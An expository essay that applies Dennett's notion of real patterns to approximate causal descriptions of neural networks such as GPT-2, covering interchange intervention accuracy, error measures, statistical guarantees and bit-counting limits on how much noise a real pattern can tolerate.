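# Real patterns with noise as a model for approximate descriptions of neural networks

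## What makes a noisy pattern real?

A real pattern is a regularity that lets us describe some data in fewer bits than an item-by-item list would take. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed the idea in *Real Patterns* (1991) while trying to settle whether beliefs exist, and *Dennett's Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (Millhouse, 2026) applies it to open questions in science and philosophy. The idea is attractive for studying neural networks mainly because a pattern can be real even if its description gets some of the data wrong, and researchers' short descriptions of what a network does nearly always get something wrong.

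For example, English verbs agree with their subjects. In *The keys to the cabinet are on the table*, the verb agrees with *keys*, although *cabinet* is nearer. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, gives every possible next word a probability, so a researcher can feed it the sentence up to the verb and compare the probabilities of *are* and *is*. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) reports that in such a test the correct form always had the higher probability after a plural subject, and in 79% of cases after a singular one.

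"GPT-2 makes the verb agree with the subject" is therefore right most of the time. Given the errors, one could call the description false, since the network does something other than follow the rule. One could also call it roughly true, or dismiss it as a convenient summary of a test score. People who have to produce the verb in sentences of this kind get it right 85% of the time, and grammarians still accept the agreement rule.

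The difficulty is general. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) check descriptions by intervening inside networks, and in *Bucketing the Good Apples* they call middling scores "especially hard to interpret". One of their descriptions, of a GPT-2 model they had trained on a logic puzzle, held in about 78% of tests.

### Networks, high-level descriptions and bits

A neural network does a long calculation in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sums and passes the new list to the next layer. Training sets the weights through many small adjustments, and afterwards they stay fixed. The numbers passed between layers, called activations, change with the input. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers and well over a hundred million weights. After each layer it holds 768 activations for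 every token (a word or a piece of one). A six-token input, such as a sum of three numbers with its plus and equals signs, therefore produces 4,608 activations per layer and about 55,000 in all. A printout of them would be correct in every detail, but almost nobody would learn anything from it.

A high-level description replaces the printout with a few meaningful variables and steps. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained this same small GPT-2 to add three numbers between 1 and 10 until it made no mistakes, and then tried to find out how it did so. One candidate description was that the network adds the first two numbers, keeps their sum as its single intermediate variable, and then adds the third. Tests inside the network only partly supported this. Up to layer 4 the three numbers were still separate, and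 at layer 11 only the total remained. In between, the candidate did better than descriptions with other orders of adding but still failed some of the tests. This error differs in kind from GPT-2's mistakes with verbs, because the network's answers were all correct and the description was wrong about the steps that led to them.

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, likewise contrast nodes and weights with a hypothesis about the algorithm. They hold that a description that fits imperfectly can still give a genuine explanation.

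A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question, and it can be written as a single 0 or 1. Ten bits can pick out one item among 1,024, because ten yes-or-no answers can combine in 2^10 ways. Bits are useful here because a rule and the list of its failures can both be written as messages, and we can measure the lengths of both messages in bits.

### The bar-code frames

People constantly predict one another's behavior, and do it well, by attributing beliefs and desires. Philosophers still tended to think that either beliefs exist or neuroscience will show that they don't. Dennett looked for a simpler case in which an answer between these two is plainly right.

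He wrote a program that prints a window of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row runs ten black, ten white, ten black and so on, which makes five black squares with white gaps between them. He named this pattern *bar code*. The program then spoils a share of the dots at random, and that share is the noise rate. Six runs gave six frames, A to F. Bedau and Humphreys (2008), in *Emergence*, reprint the article; the rates are these:

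| Frame | Noise rate | Spoiled dots out of 900 (about) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 225 |
| B | 10% | 90 |
| C | 25% | 225 |
| D | 1% | 9 |
| E | 33% | 297 |
| F | 50% | 450 |

In D the squares are easy to see, with a few stray specks. A and C have the same noise rate, but different dots are wrong. F looks like static. Its noise rate is 50%, so each dot is as likely to be wrong as right, and knowing the bar code doesn't help in guessing the dot.

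Dennett resists the claim that bar code is present in all six frames and hidden in F, though someone who knows how the frames were made may be inclined to accept it. For him, a pattern is something that an observer could in principle recognise, so an indiscernible pattern is close to a contradiction. He makes "in principle" exact by asking how long a message must be to send a frame to someone who cannot see it.

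The crudest method is the bit map, which lists the color of each dot in order. It takes one bit per dot, or 900 bits, for every possible frame. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin had already used this baseline to define randomness. A series is random if the smallest program that can print it has about as many bits as the series itself. A series therefore has a pattern if there is a shorter way to specify it.

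Frame D has a description shorter than its 900-bit bit map. The sender can transmit "ten rows of ninety, ten black then ten white and so on, except for dots 57, 88" and the rest of the exceptions. Ten bits are enough to give the address of any dot, so nine exceptions take about 90 bits, and the description is shorter than the bit map as long as the rule takes fewer than 810. Frame F has no such description. Its exceptions take as many bits as the bit map, and adding the rule tends to bring the whole message to slightly over 900 bits.

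For the frames in between, the message has to be "suitably encoded", because the way the sender encodes the exceptions can determine whether it is shorter than the bit map. At ten bits an address, the 225 exceptions in frame A would take 2,250 bits, far more than the 900 in the bit map. A more efficient code can bring them under 900.

Ordinary file compression shows the same gradual loss. The website Geometry Matters reproduces a test by Tyler Millhouse that used six checkerboard images, each noisier than the last and 65 KB before compression. After compression, they took up 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 KB.

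From this comes the criterion. A pattern exists in some data, and is real, if there is a description of the data more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, writes the length of a description as a sum of two parts:

description length = L(M) + L(D | M)

Here M is the rule and D the data. The first term is the rule cost, often written K, and the second is the number of bits needed to put right whatever the rule gets wrong. He tries the sum on a string of 16 bits, 0110111001101110, with three candidate rules:

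- "Repeat 01 eight times" costs 2 bits and gets ten digits wrong, for a total of 12.
- "Repeat 01101111 twice" costs 8 bits and gets two digits wrong, for a total of 10.
- Copying out the string costs 16 bits and gets nothing wrong.

To keep the arithmetic simple, he counts one bit for each error and none for the instruction to repeat. By this count, the middle rule gives the shortest description on his list, even with its errors. But the list leaves out the best rule, which is to write 01101110 twice. That takes 8 bits and makes no errors.

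The last clause of the criterion covers omissions of this sort. Whether a shorter description of the data exists does not depend on anyone having thought of it. Dennett illustrates this with frame B. Writing each group of four of its 900 bits as one of sixteen symbols hides the bars from a human reader, because groups of four do not line up with runs of ten. The data are unchanged, and the same short message still reproduces them. Similarly, a printout of a network's activations looks like static, but that is weak evidence about whether a short description of it exists.

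Under a strict reading of the clause, frame F may have a pattern after all. A computer's "random" numbers come from a short routine, and anyone with the routine and its starting value can generate the same numbers again, as the article notes in a footnote. If the printing program, the routine and the starting value together fit into fewer than 900 bits, F has a short description, though neither a person looking at the frame nor ordinary compression software would find it. We can safely call F patternless only if the noise is truly random or the sender may not use the routine.

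Sending the single letter F does not count as a shorter description of a frame than its bit map, because the letter works only for a receiver who already has the six frames and their names. A system that could name every possible frame of 900 dots would need names 900 bits long, the same length as the bit map. Likewise, a short label for a network's behaviour saves nothing if the receiver needs the behaviour spelt out before the label means anything.

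### Three attitudes to noise

People who agree that a frame contains bar code may still need different descriptions of it. Some need every detail, so they describe frame A as bar code with exceptions at dots 7, 8, 11 and so on. This description is lossless, because the receiver can rebuild the frame exactly from it. Others care how much noise there is but not where it falls. They describe both A and C as bar code with 25% noise, although the two frames differ in many dots. Still others ignore the noise or want it removed, as a copy-editor removes misprints, and they describe A simply as bar code. The last two descriptions are lossy, because they permanently drop some detail.

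GPT-2's verb choices can be described in all three ways. Suppose a researcher records whether *is* or *are* gets the higher probability in each of a list of test sentences, using one bit per sentence. A lossless description would be "the form that agrees with the subject, except in sentences 4, 19, 31" and so on. Another researcher might report that the correct form gets the higher probability every time after plural subjects and 79% of the time after singular ones. A third might say only that GPT-2 has learned agreement.

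Counting bits can distinguish a real pattern from a spurious one only when the descriptions are lossless. "Bar code" takes the same few bits whether it describes D, where it is nearly perfect, or F, where it is worthless. If a description can leave out the exceptions without counting their bits, any short phrase beats any bit map. So a test of whether a pattern is real has to count the bits needed to specify the exceptions. Once a pattern passes that test, people can decide how much of the noise to include when they describe it.

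A description that gives only the noise rate is also useful for producing more signals of the same kind. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a review of a later book by the same philosopher, distinguishes this task from copying one particular signal. Randomness makes copying hard but adds very little difficulty to producing similar signals, since one can model coin tosses by tossing a coin. Someone who wants more frames like A needs only the bar-code rule, the 25% figure and a source of chance. Someone who wants a stand-in for GPT-2 that makes the right proportion of slips may likewise be satisfied with the 79% figure, but won't be able to tell from it which sentences GPT-2 gets wrong.

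For Dennett, the choice among these attitudes is practical and depends on how quickly one can spot the simple pattern, how dangerous the errors are and how much effort is available for calculation. Scientists and engineers make such choices too, for example when engineers use Newton's mechanics and accept errors that Einstein's would remove. Two observers of the same data may disagree about which parts are pattern and which are noise.

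### Noise without randomness

Someone added the noise to the frames, but the article's other main example, the mathematician John Horton Conway's Game of Life, has no random step. It runs on a grid of square cells, each of them on or off. At each tick, every cell counts how many of its eight neighbours are on. If the count is exactly two, the cell stays as it is. If it is exactly three, the cell is on at the next tick. With any other count, it is off. These are the only rules, so a patient person can work out each later grid exactly from the present one.

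Under this law, a group of five cells called a glider changes shape each tick and regains its original shape after four ticks, one cell further along a diagonal. An eater is an arrangement that can destroy a glider in four ticks and repair itself. The law is stated without reference to either, and no cell ever moves, but describing the grid in terms of gliders and eaters can greatly shorten the description. On a grid of 100 by 100 cells, the bit map for one tick takes 10,000 bits. If the grid holds only a glider, its place, heading and current shape take 18 bits, plus the bits needed to define a glider once.

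Statements about gliders need a qualifier such as "usually" or "provided nothing gets in the way", because stray debris from an earlier collision can break a glider and make the forecast fail. The failure is still deterministic, since every cell followed the law at every tick, but the forecast left out debris that was already on the grid. Noise in this setting is whatever a given description omits or gets wrong. Describing the grid in terms of gliders therefore introduces noise that a cell-by-cell description of the same grid doesn't have.

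Dennett then moves up several levels of description. Gliders and eaters can serve as the parts of a universal Turing machine, a device that can run any program. It would need about ten trillion cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres across if each cell were a millimetre wide. Dennett imagines this machine playing chess against itself. To predict what comes next, an observer who sees only cells must calculate trillions of them through hundreds of thousands of ticks, while one who sees a chess player can work out the likely move mentally. The second observer is more likely to be wrong, since the program may play badly or debris may wreck the machine in the middle of a game.

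The article uses "compression" for two different kinds of saving. In the example of the frames, a pattern saves bits in transmission. In the Game of Life, the starting grid and Conway's law already determine everything that follows, so the law compresses the grid's history very well. Describing the grid in chess terms mainly saves calculation compared with applying the law. The difference matters for neural networks because a network's weights also determine its response to every input, and a high-level description may save a researcher a lot of work without being the shortest way to specify what the network does.

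A trained network is more like the Life grid than like the frames, because the same input leads to the same activations each time. When GPT-2 ranks the wrong verb first, it does so because of something the agreement rule leaves out, not because of chance.

Some descriptions of networks are accurate only with a qualification. Suppose we tell a language model that Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie, then ask who loves pie. On the usual account, the model locates pie in the second clause and retrieves the name from that position. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested this account on lists of twenty such clauses. It held at the beginning and end of the list, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour. The description should therefore be limited to clauses near either end of the list.

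### From beliefs to language models

Dennett called his view of beliefs mild realism and placed it between those of Jerry Fodor and Paul Churchland. Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the brain contains structures that correspond to them, while Churchland expected neuroscience to replace beliefs with something better. Dennett thought both had gone beyond the evidence. In his view, the pattern of beliefs is real because it lets us predict what people do with a manageable amount of effort.

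The frames can mislead as a model of brains or networks because they were made by adding noise to a clean pattern. Brons (2019), in *Patterns, Noise, and Beliefs*, distinguishes noise that disturbs a once-clean signal from noise that is there from the start, like the hiss in a sound recording. He argues that the analogy with beliefs needs the second kind. The observer has the frame, speckles included, and bar code is an idealisation that the observer finds in it. GPT-2 is a case of this kind, since nobody wrote a clean rule of agreement into it and then added noise to it.

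In a *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* article on what the success of language models means for linguistics, Futrell and Mahowald argue that linguistic structure is a real pattern. On their view, "grammatical subject" is not a fiction even if a network can handle English with no grammar built in. Their main example is subject-verb agreement. The processes that choose the verb form are probably messy and mixed, and may match categories such as "subject" only very noisily, but an account without those categories would be hopelessly complex. They borrow a comparison from Dennett's earlier writing, in which aliens who knew all of atomic physics could predict that a clump of atoms will move towards a coffee shop but would miss that a person wants coffee.

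Their diagram has three levels. The weights and activations are at the bottom. The middle level consists of circuits, parts of the network that approximately compute things like whether a word is a singular subject. Grammar is at the top, and they describe it as a "(potentially leaky) abstraction" that supports prediction and reasoning about what would happen if things were different. Programmers say an abstraction leaks when details it should hide affect the result, and GPT-2's misses after singular subjects are leaks in this sense.

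They also require more than the 1991 bit map test, which depends only on the length of the description. On their account, a real pattern enables simple prediction, compression and causal modelling. The diagram is a schematic with no bit count, so it doesn't show whether the agreement rule, together with its exceptions, is shorter than a plain list of GPT-2's choices.

Some commentators asked whether such patterns belong to the language or to the head. In their reply, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) say that beliefs are a better comparison for grammar than the Game of Life. Life's complicated objects arise from a simple law, whereas the grammar that linguists write down is a simpler description of a complicated brain or language model. They recall Dennett's example that people believe the moon is not cheese, though most had never had the thought before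 someone mentioned it.

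## How is the fit between a high-level description and a network measured?

The small GPT-2 that learned to add three numbers always gave the right total, but its answers could not show which two numbers it added first, because every order gives the same total. To test a description of the steps, a researcher has to change something inside the network and check whether the answer changes as the description predicts. Such tests are based on causal abstraction, a relation that holds when interventions on a high-level description and the corresponding interventions on the network have matching effects.

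Testing on ordinary inputs can also fail to reveal what a network responds to. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on 60,000 handwritten digits in which the hue of the ink went with the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on new examples of the same kind. The researchers then edited individual digits, and the networks' answers differed from the labels based on shape in 26% of the edits. Labels based on hue differ from those based on shape just as often. A test set in which hue and shape always go together can't show which one a network uses, no matter how many examples it contains.

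### Causal models and alignment maps

A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a rule for each variable that determines its value from the values of others. The description of the adding network has five variables: the inputs x, y and z, the sum S and the total T. Its rules are S = x + y and T = S + z. To run the model, we set the inputs and apply the rules in order. An intervention replaces one of the rules with a fixed value. If we hold S at 9, T is 9 + z whatever the values of x and y.

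A neural network is also a causal model. Its variables are the inputs, activations and outputs, and its weights determine the rules relating them. Researchers can read and set every activation exactly, which nobody can do with the weather, a brain or an economy. For this reason, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, hold claims about network structure to a stricter standard of testing.

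The network and the description have different variables, so comparing them requires an alignment map. The map sorts the network's activations into groups, one for each variable in the description and one more for the activations that the description ignores. For each variable, the map also includes a function that computes the variable's value from the activations in that variable's group.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives the example of a circuit that takes four bits, checks whether the first two are equal and whether the last two are equal, and outputs 1 if the two checks agree. A network for the same task has four inputs, two layers of four units and one output. In the first layer, one unit computes x1 − x2 and another computes x2 − x1, and both replace a negative result with 0. These two units are equal exactly when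 x1 and x2 are equal, so the map uses them to determine whether the first two bits match. The map assigns the whole second layer to the ignored group because nothing in the circuit corresponds to it.

In trained networks, though, one activation usually helps to represent several things. A toy model in *Causal Abstraction* stores two bits in two activations, rotated by 20 degrees. If both bits are 0, both activations are 0. If both bits are 1, the activations are about 1.28 and 0.60. If we copy only the first activation from the second case into the first case, the activations become 1.28 and 0. Undoing the rotation then gives 1.20 and 0.44, which are not possible values for bits. To change one bit without affecting the other, we have to undo the rotation, change the bit and rotate back.

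Distributed alignment search looks for such a rotation in a real network by adjusting it until swaps have the predicted effects. The variable then occupies a few directions in the space of activations, and a swap changes activations only along those directions. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) uses only linear maps of this kind because success with a more flexible map is weaker evidence, and the relation is provably trivial if any map is allowed.

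### Two routes to one answer

Suppose we intervene on the network and want to know the effect in the terms of the description. One route is to carry out the intervention, let the network run and translate the resulting activations. The other is to translate the intervention first, carry it out on the description and run that. The description is an exact abstraction of the network if both routes lead to the same result for every intervention that the map can translate:

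translate(run(network, intervention)) = run(description, translate(intervention))

Many changes to a network have no translation. For example, altering half of the activations that hold S doesn't set S to any value, so the condition excludes such changes.

In the adding network, nobody knows beforehand which activations stand for S = 9, so an interchange intervention takes them from another run. Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6), for which the description has S = 9. We run the network on the source and record the activations in the group for S. Then we run it on the base, replace that group's activations with the recorded ones, and let the run finish. In the description, S is now 9 and z is still 3, so the prediction is 9 + 3 = 12. If the network outputs 12, it agrees with the description for this intervention.

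Any other output counts against the description, and its value may hint at what the activations hold. An output of 6, the base's total, suggests that the activations don't affect the answer. An output of 15 suggests that they already hold the source's total, and an output of 9 suggests that they hold only one of the three numbers.

An output of 12 doesn't show which two numbers the network adds first. Each source number is 3 more than the base number in the same position, so replacing any two of them adds 6. If the network adds y and z first and the swapped activations hold that sum, it will also output 12. With (4, 7, 10) as the source, the output would be 14 if the swapped sum is x + y, 16 if it is x + z and 18 if it is y + z. A fair test therefore needs many pairs of base and source inputs. With numbers from 1 to 10, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs, so testing a sample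 is often more practical than testing them all.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, the share of interchange interventions whose result the description predicts correctly:

IIA = swaps after which the network and the description give the same answer ÷ all swaps tested

Geiger and colleagues define this fit as an expected value over a chosen distribution of interventions, so a score is meaningful only if that distribution is specified. In one of their examples, the network must determine whether two pairs of shapes both match or both fail to match. Three shapes give 81 possible inputs. Swapping one intermediate variable allows 6,561 combinations of base and source, and swapping both from separate sources allows 531,441. They set the network's weights by hand so that the description predicts the result of every swap, giving an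 IIA of 100%. When a network learns the task by training, its weights give no clue to the algorithm, but a learned rotation can still reveal an exact fit.

If the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so IIA is the share of ordinary inputs on which the network and the description agree.

IIA uses only the description's final answer after the swap. Muratore and Mathis point this out and base a method on it. For a multiple-choice question, the usual practice is to write out a full algorithm that finds the matching option, records its position and outputs the label there. Muratore and Mathis wrote only a list of possible answers and a rule for which answer a swap should produce, and they took the expected answers from the unmodified network. On a standard benchmark, their method did as well as the usual one with the same amount of data and training. So a high IIA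 can support the claim that certain activations carry the position of the right option, but it doesn't support any particular account of how the network found that option.

### From exact to approximate abstraction

A single mismatch makes an exact abstraction fail. Beckers and Halpern gave an exact definition of abstraction in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), but they expected most real mappings between levels to be only approximately correct and named approximate abstraction as a next step. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern developed it in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019).

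The running example is El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific. The low-level model has wind speeds and sea temperatures at many points on a grid, and the high-level model has one variable for wind and one for temperature. The high-level model's predictions are close to the outcomes but don't match them exactly. Measuring how close they are requires a distance between high-level states. For every combination of an intervention and background conditions, one calculates the high-level result in two ways. The first is to run the low-level model and translate its outcome to the high level, and the second is to translate the intervention and conditions first and then run the high-level model. The largest distance between the two results, over all combinations, is the error of the description. If the error is at most α, the description is an approximate abstraction to within α, and if α =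 0, the abstraction is exact.

The user chooses which distance to use. One researcher may care about errors in a person's height and another about errors in gender, so the same description can be good for one and poor for the other.

Taking the worst case over everything can be too harsh. For example, "Set the room to 70°F" covers superheating one corner and freezing the rest, as long as the average is 70°F. Beckers and colleagues therefore add probabilistic versions. One averages the error over background conditions but still takes the worst intervention, and another gives the probability that the error exceeds a chosen size. They also account for how likely each way of carrying out an intervention is, so the superheated corner counts for very little if the heater has a fan.

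The 2025 definition in *Causal Abstraction* is more general. The user chooses how to score the match between two results, how much weight to give each intervention, and how to combine the scores into one number. IIA is the case in which a match scores 1, a mismatch scores 0, and the scores are averaged. Geiger and colleagues say the right choice depends on the use. Safety applications may require a perfect fit on some inputs but only a rough fit on others.

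One of their examples shows how much the measured fit depends on these choices. It compares the last digit of a sum with the sum of the two last digits. For 7 + 5, these are 2 and 12, so the error is 10. The error is 10 whenever there is a carry, which happens for 45 of the 100 pairs of last digits, and 0 otherwise. They give the average error, 4.5. The worst-case error is 10, and the share of exact matches is 55%.

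Different measures can also rank two descriptions differently. Here are invented results for two descriptions of an adding network, with five equally common kinds of swap:

| Kind of swap | Network's answer | Description A predicts | Description B predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 14 |
| 2 | 15 | 15 | 13 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| 5 | 17 | 25 | 19 |
| Average error | | 1.6 | 2 |
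| Worst-case error | | 8 | 2 |
| IIA | | 80% | 0% |

A is better by average error and by IIA, and B is better by worst-case error. A suits someone who needs the exact answer most of the time, while B suits someone who can't tolerate an error of more than 2. The comparison also depends on the weights. If the fifth kind made up half of all swaps, A's average error would rise to 4, and B would have the lower average error too.

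Researchers use both average and worst-case error. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2026) cites earlier methods that average over interventions and one that takes the worst case. Its own method averages over interventions but takes the worst case over a range of plausible background conditions, so that a description doesn't depend on the one set of conditions it was learned in. Average error is easier to estimate from a random sample of swaps, because the sample may miss the worst swap and so underestimate the worst-case error.

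### Do the measures detect bad descriptions?

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) tested more than thirty measures on ten simulated systems that have an accepted high-level description. These include a gas of particles with its gas law, predators and prey with the equations for their numbers, an old microprocessor simulated transistor by transistor, and a transformer (the type of network GPT-2 is) compiled from a known program. For each system, the researchers built the alignment map by hand and made invalid versions by spoiling the model, the map or the conditions. To count as good, a measure had to give valid descriptions an error of at most 0.10 and invalid ones an error of at least 0.15.

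Many measures did badly. Some apply only to systems that change over time, and several information-theoretic ones gave high errors to valid descriptions. The measures from causal abstraction separated valid descriptions from invalid ones most reliably.

Six further tests each contained one deliberate flaw that did not show in ordinary behavior or showed only under particular interventions. No measure that compares outputs, sensitivity to inputs or information content caught the flaws consistently. Minimum description length is one of the measures that compare outputs. It counts bits much as Dennett's test does, but scores a description by its fit to ordinary outputs.

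IIA caught two of the six flaws. It missed the other four, including a hidden common cause and a leak through parts of the system that the description ignored. IIA compares only final outputs, so an intermediate variable can be wrong without lowering the score.

The same researchers propose a replacement, the causal abstraction error. It averages the distance between the two routes over random interventions, some of them on several variables at once. It also scrambles the parts of the system that the description ignores, to test whether they affect the answer. This measure detected all six flaws, while the versions without scrambling missed the hidden common cause and the leak.

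For most systems, about 30 random interventions were enough to tell a valid description from an invalid one, but rare errors take more. In one experiment, a false description of a network that ranks numbers failed only when the first number in the list was the smallest, which happens one time in ten for a list of ten. The number of interventions needed to catch the error grew in proportion to the length of the list and did not depend on the size of the network. By the same reasoning, if a description fails on 1% of interventions, about 300 random interventions give a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

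IIA's four misses are good evidence against relying on it alone, because the right answer was known in each case. The new measure's perfect score is less impressive, since the same team designed both the measure and the flaws. Only two of the benchmark systems contain ignored parts, so there was nothing to scramble in the others. Every system also came with a correct alignment map, which nobody has for GPT-2. Méloux and colleagues accept that their measure can't by itself rule out a map contrived to pass.

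### Statistical guarantees

An IIA score usually comes from a sample of swaps, so it has a margin of error. If 80 of 100 swaps match, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 94% for the true rate. Narrowing the margin to five points either way takes 738 swaps. The interval assumes that the researcher fixed the number of swaps in advance. If the researcher instead stops when the score looks good, the interval can miss the true rate more than 5% of the time.

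*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses ranges for the true score that remain valid however often one checks the results and whenever one stops. In the sharper of two versions, an imaginary gambler bets against each possible value of the score. If a value is correct, the bets are fair and the gambler's money is unlikely ever to grow twentyfold. The range consists of the values against which the money has not grown twentyfold.

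Asiaee tried this on a network that reads handwritten digits with over 98% accuracy, after shrinking its second hidden layer from 512 units in several ways. Each swap copied the values of some of the remaining units from the run on one image into the run on another. When each unit had a 10% chance of being in the swap, one version with 256 units gave the same answer as the full network 98.4% of the time. The betting method needed 93 tests to certify an agreement rate of at least 90%, and the Hoeffding method needed 1,219. Raising the chance to 50% lowered the same version's agreement to 55.9%, and none of the shrunken networks reached 90%.

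The result also depended on how outputs were compared. At the 50% setting, one comparison gave 0.674 by counting matching answers and 0.578 by comparing the whole probability distribution. With milder swaps, there was no detectable difference.

A second experiment used GPT-2 on unfinished sentences about two people. In one of them, Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands a drink to somebody, so the missing last word should be *Mary*. Researchers had identified small sets of 3 to 13 components that seem to produce this behavior. Copying only these components from a normal run into a run on a corrupted sentence recovered 96% to 97% of the normal preference for the right name. For every set, the betting method certified a recovery of at least 90% after about 100 tests.

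Such a certificate covers one score under one stated distribution of swaps. Asiaee says the method solves the problem of estimating the score but leaves open whether the description captures the network's causal structure.

Khanzadeh and colleagues offer a conditional guarantee that a description agrees with the network on interventions that nobody has run. They start with a set of candidate descriptions, choose an intervention on which the candidates disagree, and discard those that predict the wrong result. They repeat this until no intervention within a set limit can separate the remaining candidates, which took 13.6 edits per image on average for their digit networks. If the true description was among the original candidates, the remaining ones agree with the network on every intervention within the limit. Otherwise the guarantee can fail without any sign. When a network bypassed a unit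 that every candidate relied on, twenty random checks refuted 69% of these guarantees.

### Reading a score of 80%

An IIA of 80% means that in four out of five swaps tested, the network gave the answer the description predicted. It doesn't mean that the description accounts for 80% of the network or of its behavior.

The score also needs a baseline. Suppose the swapped activations don't affect the answer, so the network always gives its answer for the base input. The description will still be right whenever the base and the source have the same value for the swapped variable. For the sum of two numbers from 1 to 10, that happens in 6.7% of random pairs. For a yes-or-no variable such as "the first two bits match", it happens half the time. A score of 80% is therefore much stronger evidence that the activations matter for the sum than for the yes-or-no variable.

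Distributed alignment search adjusts the alignment map to raise this score, so the score is evidence of fit only when measured on swaps that the search didn't use. Papers also differ in how they count successes. Li and colleagues count a pair of inputs as a success only if the match holds for every variable in the description, so a description with several variables can score lower under their method than it would if each swap were counted separately.

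Finally, the figure doesn't measure how large the misses are or where they occur. Description A in the table would still score 80% if its one wrong prediction were off by 1 instead of 8. Li and colleagues call IIA a useful global summary that doesn't reveal where in the input space a description fails, so they split the inputs by how well the description fits. In the adding network, a score of about 80% could come from failures scattered over all kinds of sums, or from a description that is always right unless the sum copied from the source is 15 or more, which is the case for 21 of the 100 pairs of numbers.

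## How much noise can a real pattern tolerate?

An IIA of 80% means that a description is right 80% of the time, but we can't tell from that alone whether 80% is enough. Dennett's test sets a limit on error, because the rule and the list of its exceptions together must take fewer bits than the bit map. The limit depends on how many bits we need to list the exceptions.

### The cost of the exceptions

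Dennett's scheme needs a ten-bit address for each exception, so the 90 exceptions in frame B take 900 bits, which is as long as the bit map even without the rule. If the rule takes 50 bits, bar code is shorter than the bit map only if it gets fewer than 85 dots wrong, or about 9%. By this scheme frames A and C contain no real pattern, although anyone can see the bars in A.

A list of addresses wastes bits specifying their order, because "dots 57 and 88" and "dots 88 and 57" describe the same frame. Ninety addresses can be listed in 90! orders, so about 460 of the 900 bits only specify which order was used.

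To avoid this waste, the sender and the receiver can agree on a numbering of the possible sets of exceptions, and the sender can then transmit a single number. A row of eight dots, for example, has 28 possible pairs of exceptions, so five bits can identify any pair, while two addresses take six. A short program can turn any number into its set of exceptions, so nobody has to write out the list.

For long rows there is a simple estimate. As Vereshchagin and Vitányi explain in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*, the number of ways to change up to a share p of N bits is close to 2^(N × H(p)), provided that p is no more than one half. The number that picks out one of these ways therefore takes about N × H(p) bits. H(p) is the binary entropy:

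H(p) = p × log2(1/p) + (1 − p) × log2(1/(1 − p))

The binary entropy of the error rate is the average number of bits per dot that the sender needs to say whether the rule holds there. At an error rate of 1%, each exception takes 6.6 bits, but each dot that follows the rule takes only 0.014 bits, so the average is 0.08 bits. At 50%, every dot takes one bit, as it does in the bit map.

The bit map takes N bits, and the description takes K bits for the rule plus N × H(p) for the exceptions. The difference is

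saving ≈ N × (1 − H(p)) − K

With N = 900 and K = 50, the six frames come out as follows:

| Frame | Noise rate | Exceptions by address (bits) | Exceptions by one number (bits) | Rule and exceptions (bits) | Saving (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 90 | 73 | 123 | 777 |
| B | 10% | 900 | 422 | 472 | 428 |
| A and C | 25% | 2,250 | 730 | 780 | 120 |
| E | 33% | 2,970 | 823 | 873 | 27 |
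| F | 50% | 4,500 | 900 | 950 | −50 |

The saving falls to zero at a noise rate of about 36%. Bar code is therefore a real pattern in every frame except F.

The 50-bit length of the rule is an assumption. It matters for frame E, where bar code is real only if the rule takes less than about 77 bits. The words "ten rows of ninety: ten black, ten white" take 320 bits as ordinary computer text. At that length, bar code isn't real even in frame A, where the exceptions leave only 170 bits for the rule. A language designed for describing grids could state the same rule much more briefly.

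The standard way to make the length assigned to a rule less arbitrary is to use its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed general-purpose computer. Switching to another such computer changes these lengths by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the data, as Vereshchagin and Vitányi explain in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*. That constant can determine whether a faint pattern in 900 dots counts as real, but it seldom matters when there are millions of dots.

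The formula also assumes that black and white are about equally common. If 90% of the dots were white, the rule "all white" would have an error rate of 10%, so another rule with a 10% error rate would be no more accurate than that. And it assumes that the exceptions fall at random. If they cluster, the sender can describe them in fewer bits, so the pattern can tolerate more of them.

### The limit rises with the amount of data

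Dennett describes a frame as a window on an indefinitely larger world of further data. If the printing program continues past the bottom of the window at the same noise rate, the rule still takes 50 bits, while each new dot increases the number of bits saved. Bar code remains a real pattern up to about 46% noise with 9,000 dots, and up to about 49% with 90,000.

If we named each exception by its address, the noise limit would instead fall as the data grow, because the addresses get longer. It would be about 7% for 9,000 dots and 6% for 90,000. A pattern could then pass the test in a small sample and fail it in a larger one with the same noise rate, which is a good reason not to measure patterns this way.

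With the efficient code, a 50-bit rule that is right only 51% of the time saves as many bits as it takes to state after about 173,000 dots. A longer rule needs more dots, but always a finite number, so any rule that does even slightly better than chance is a real pattern, given enough data.

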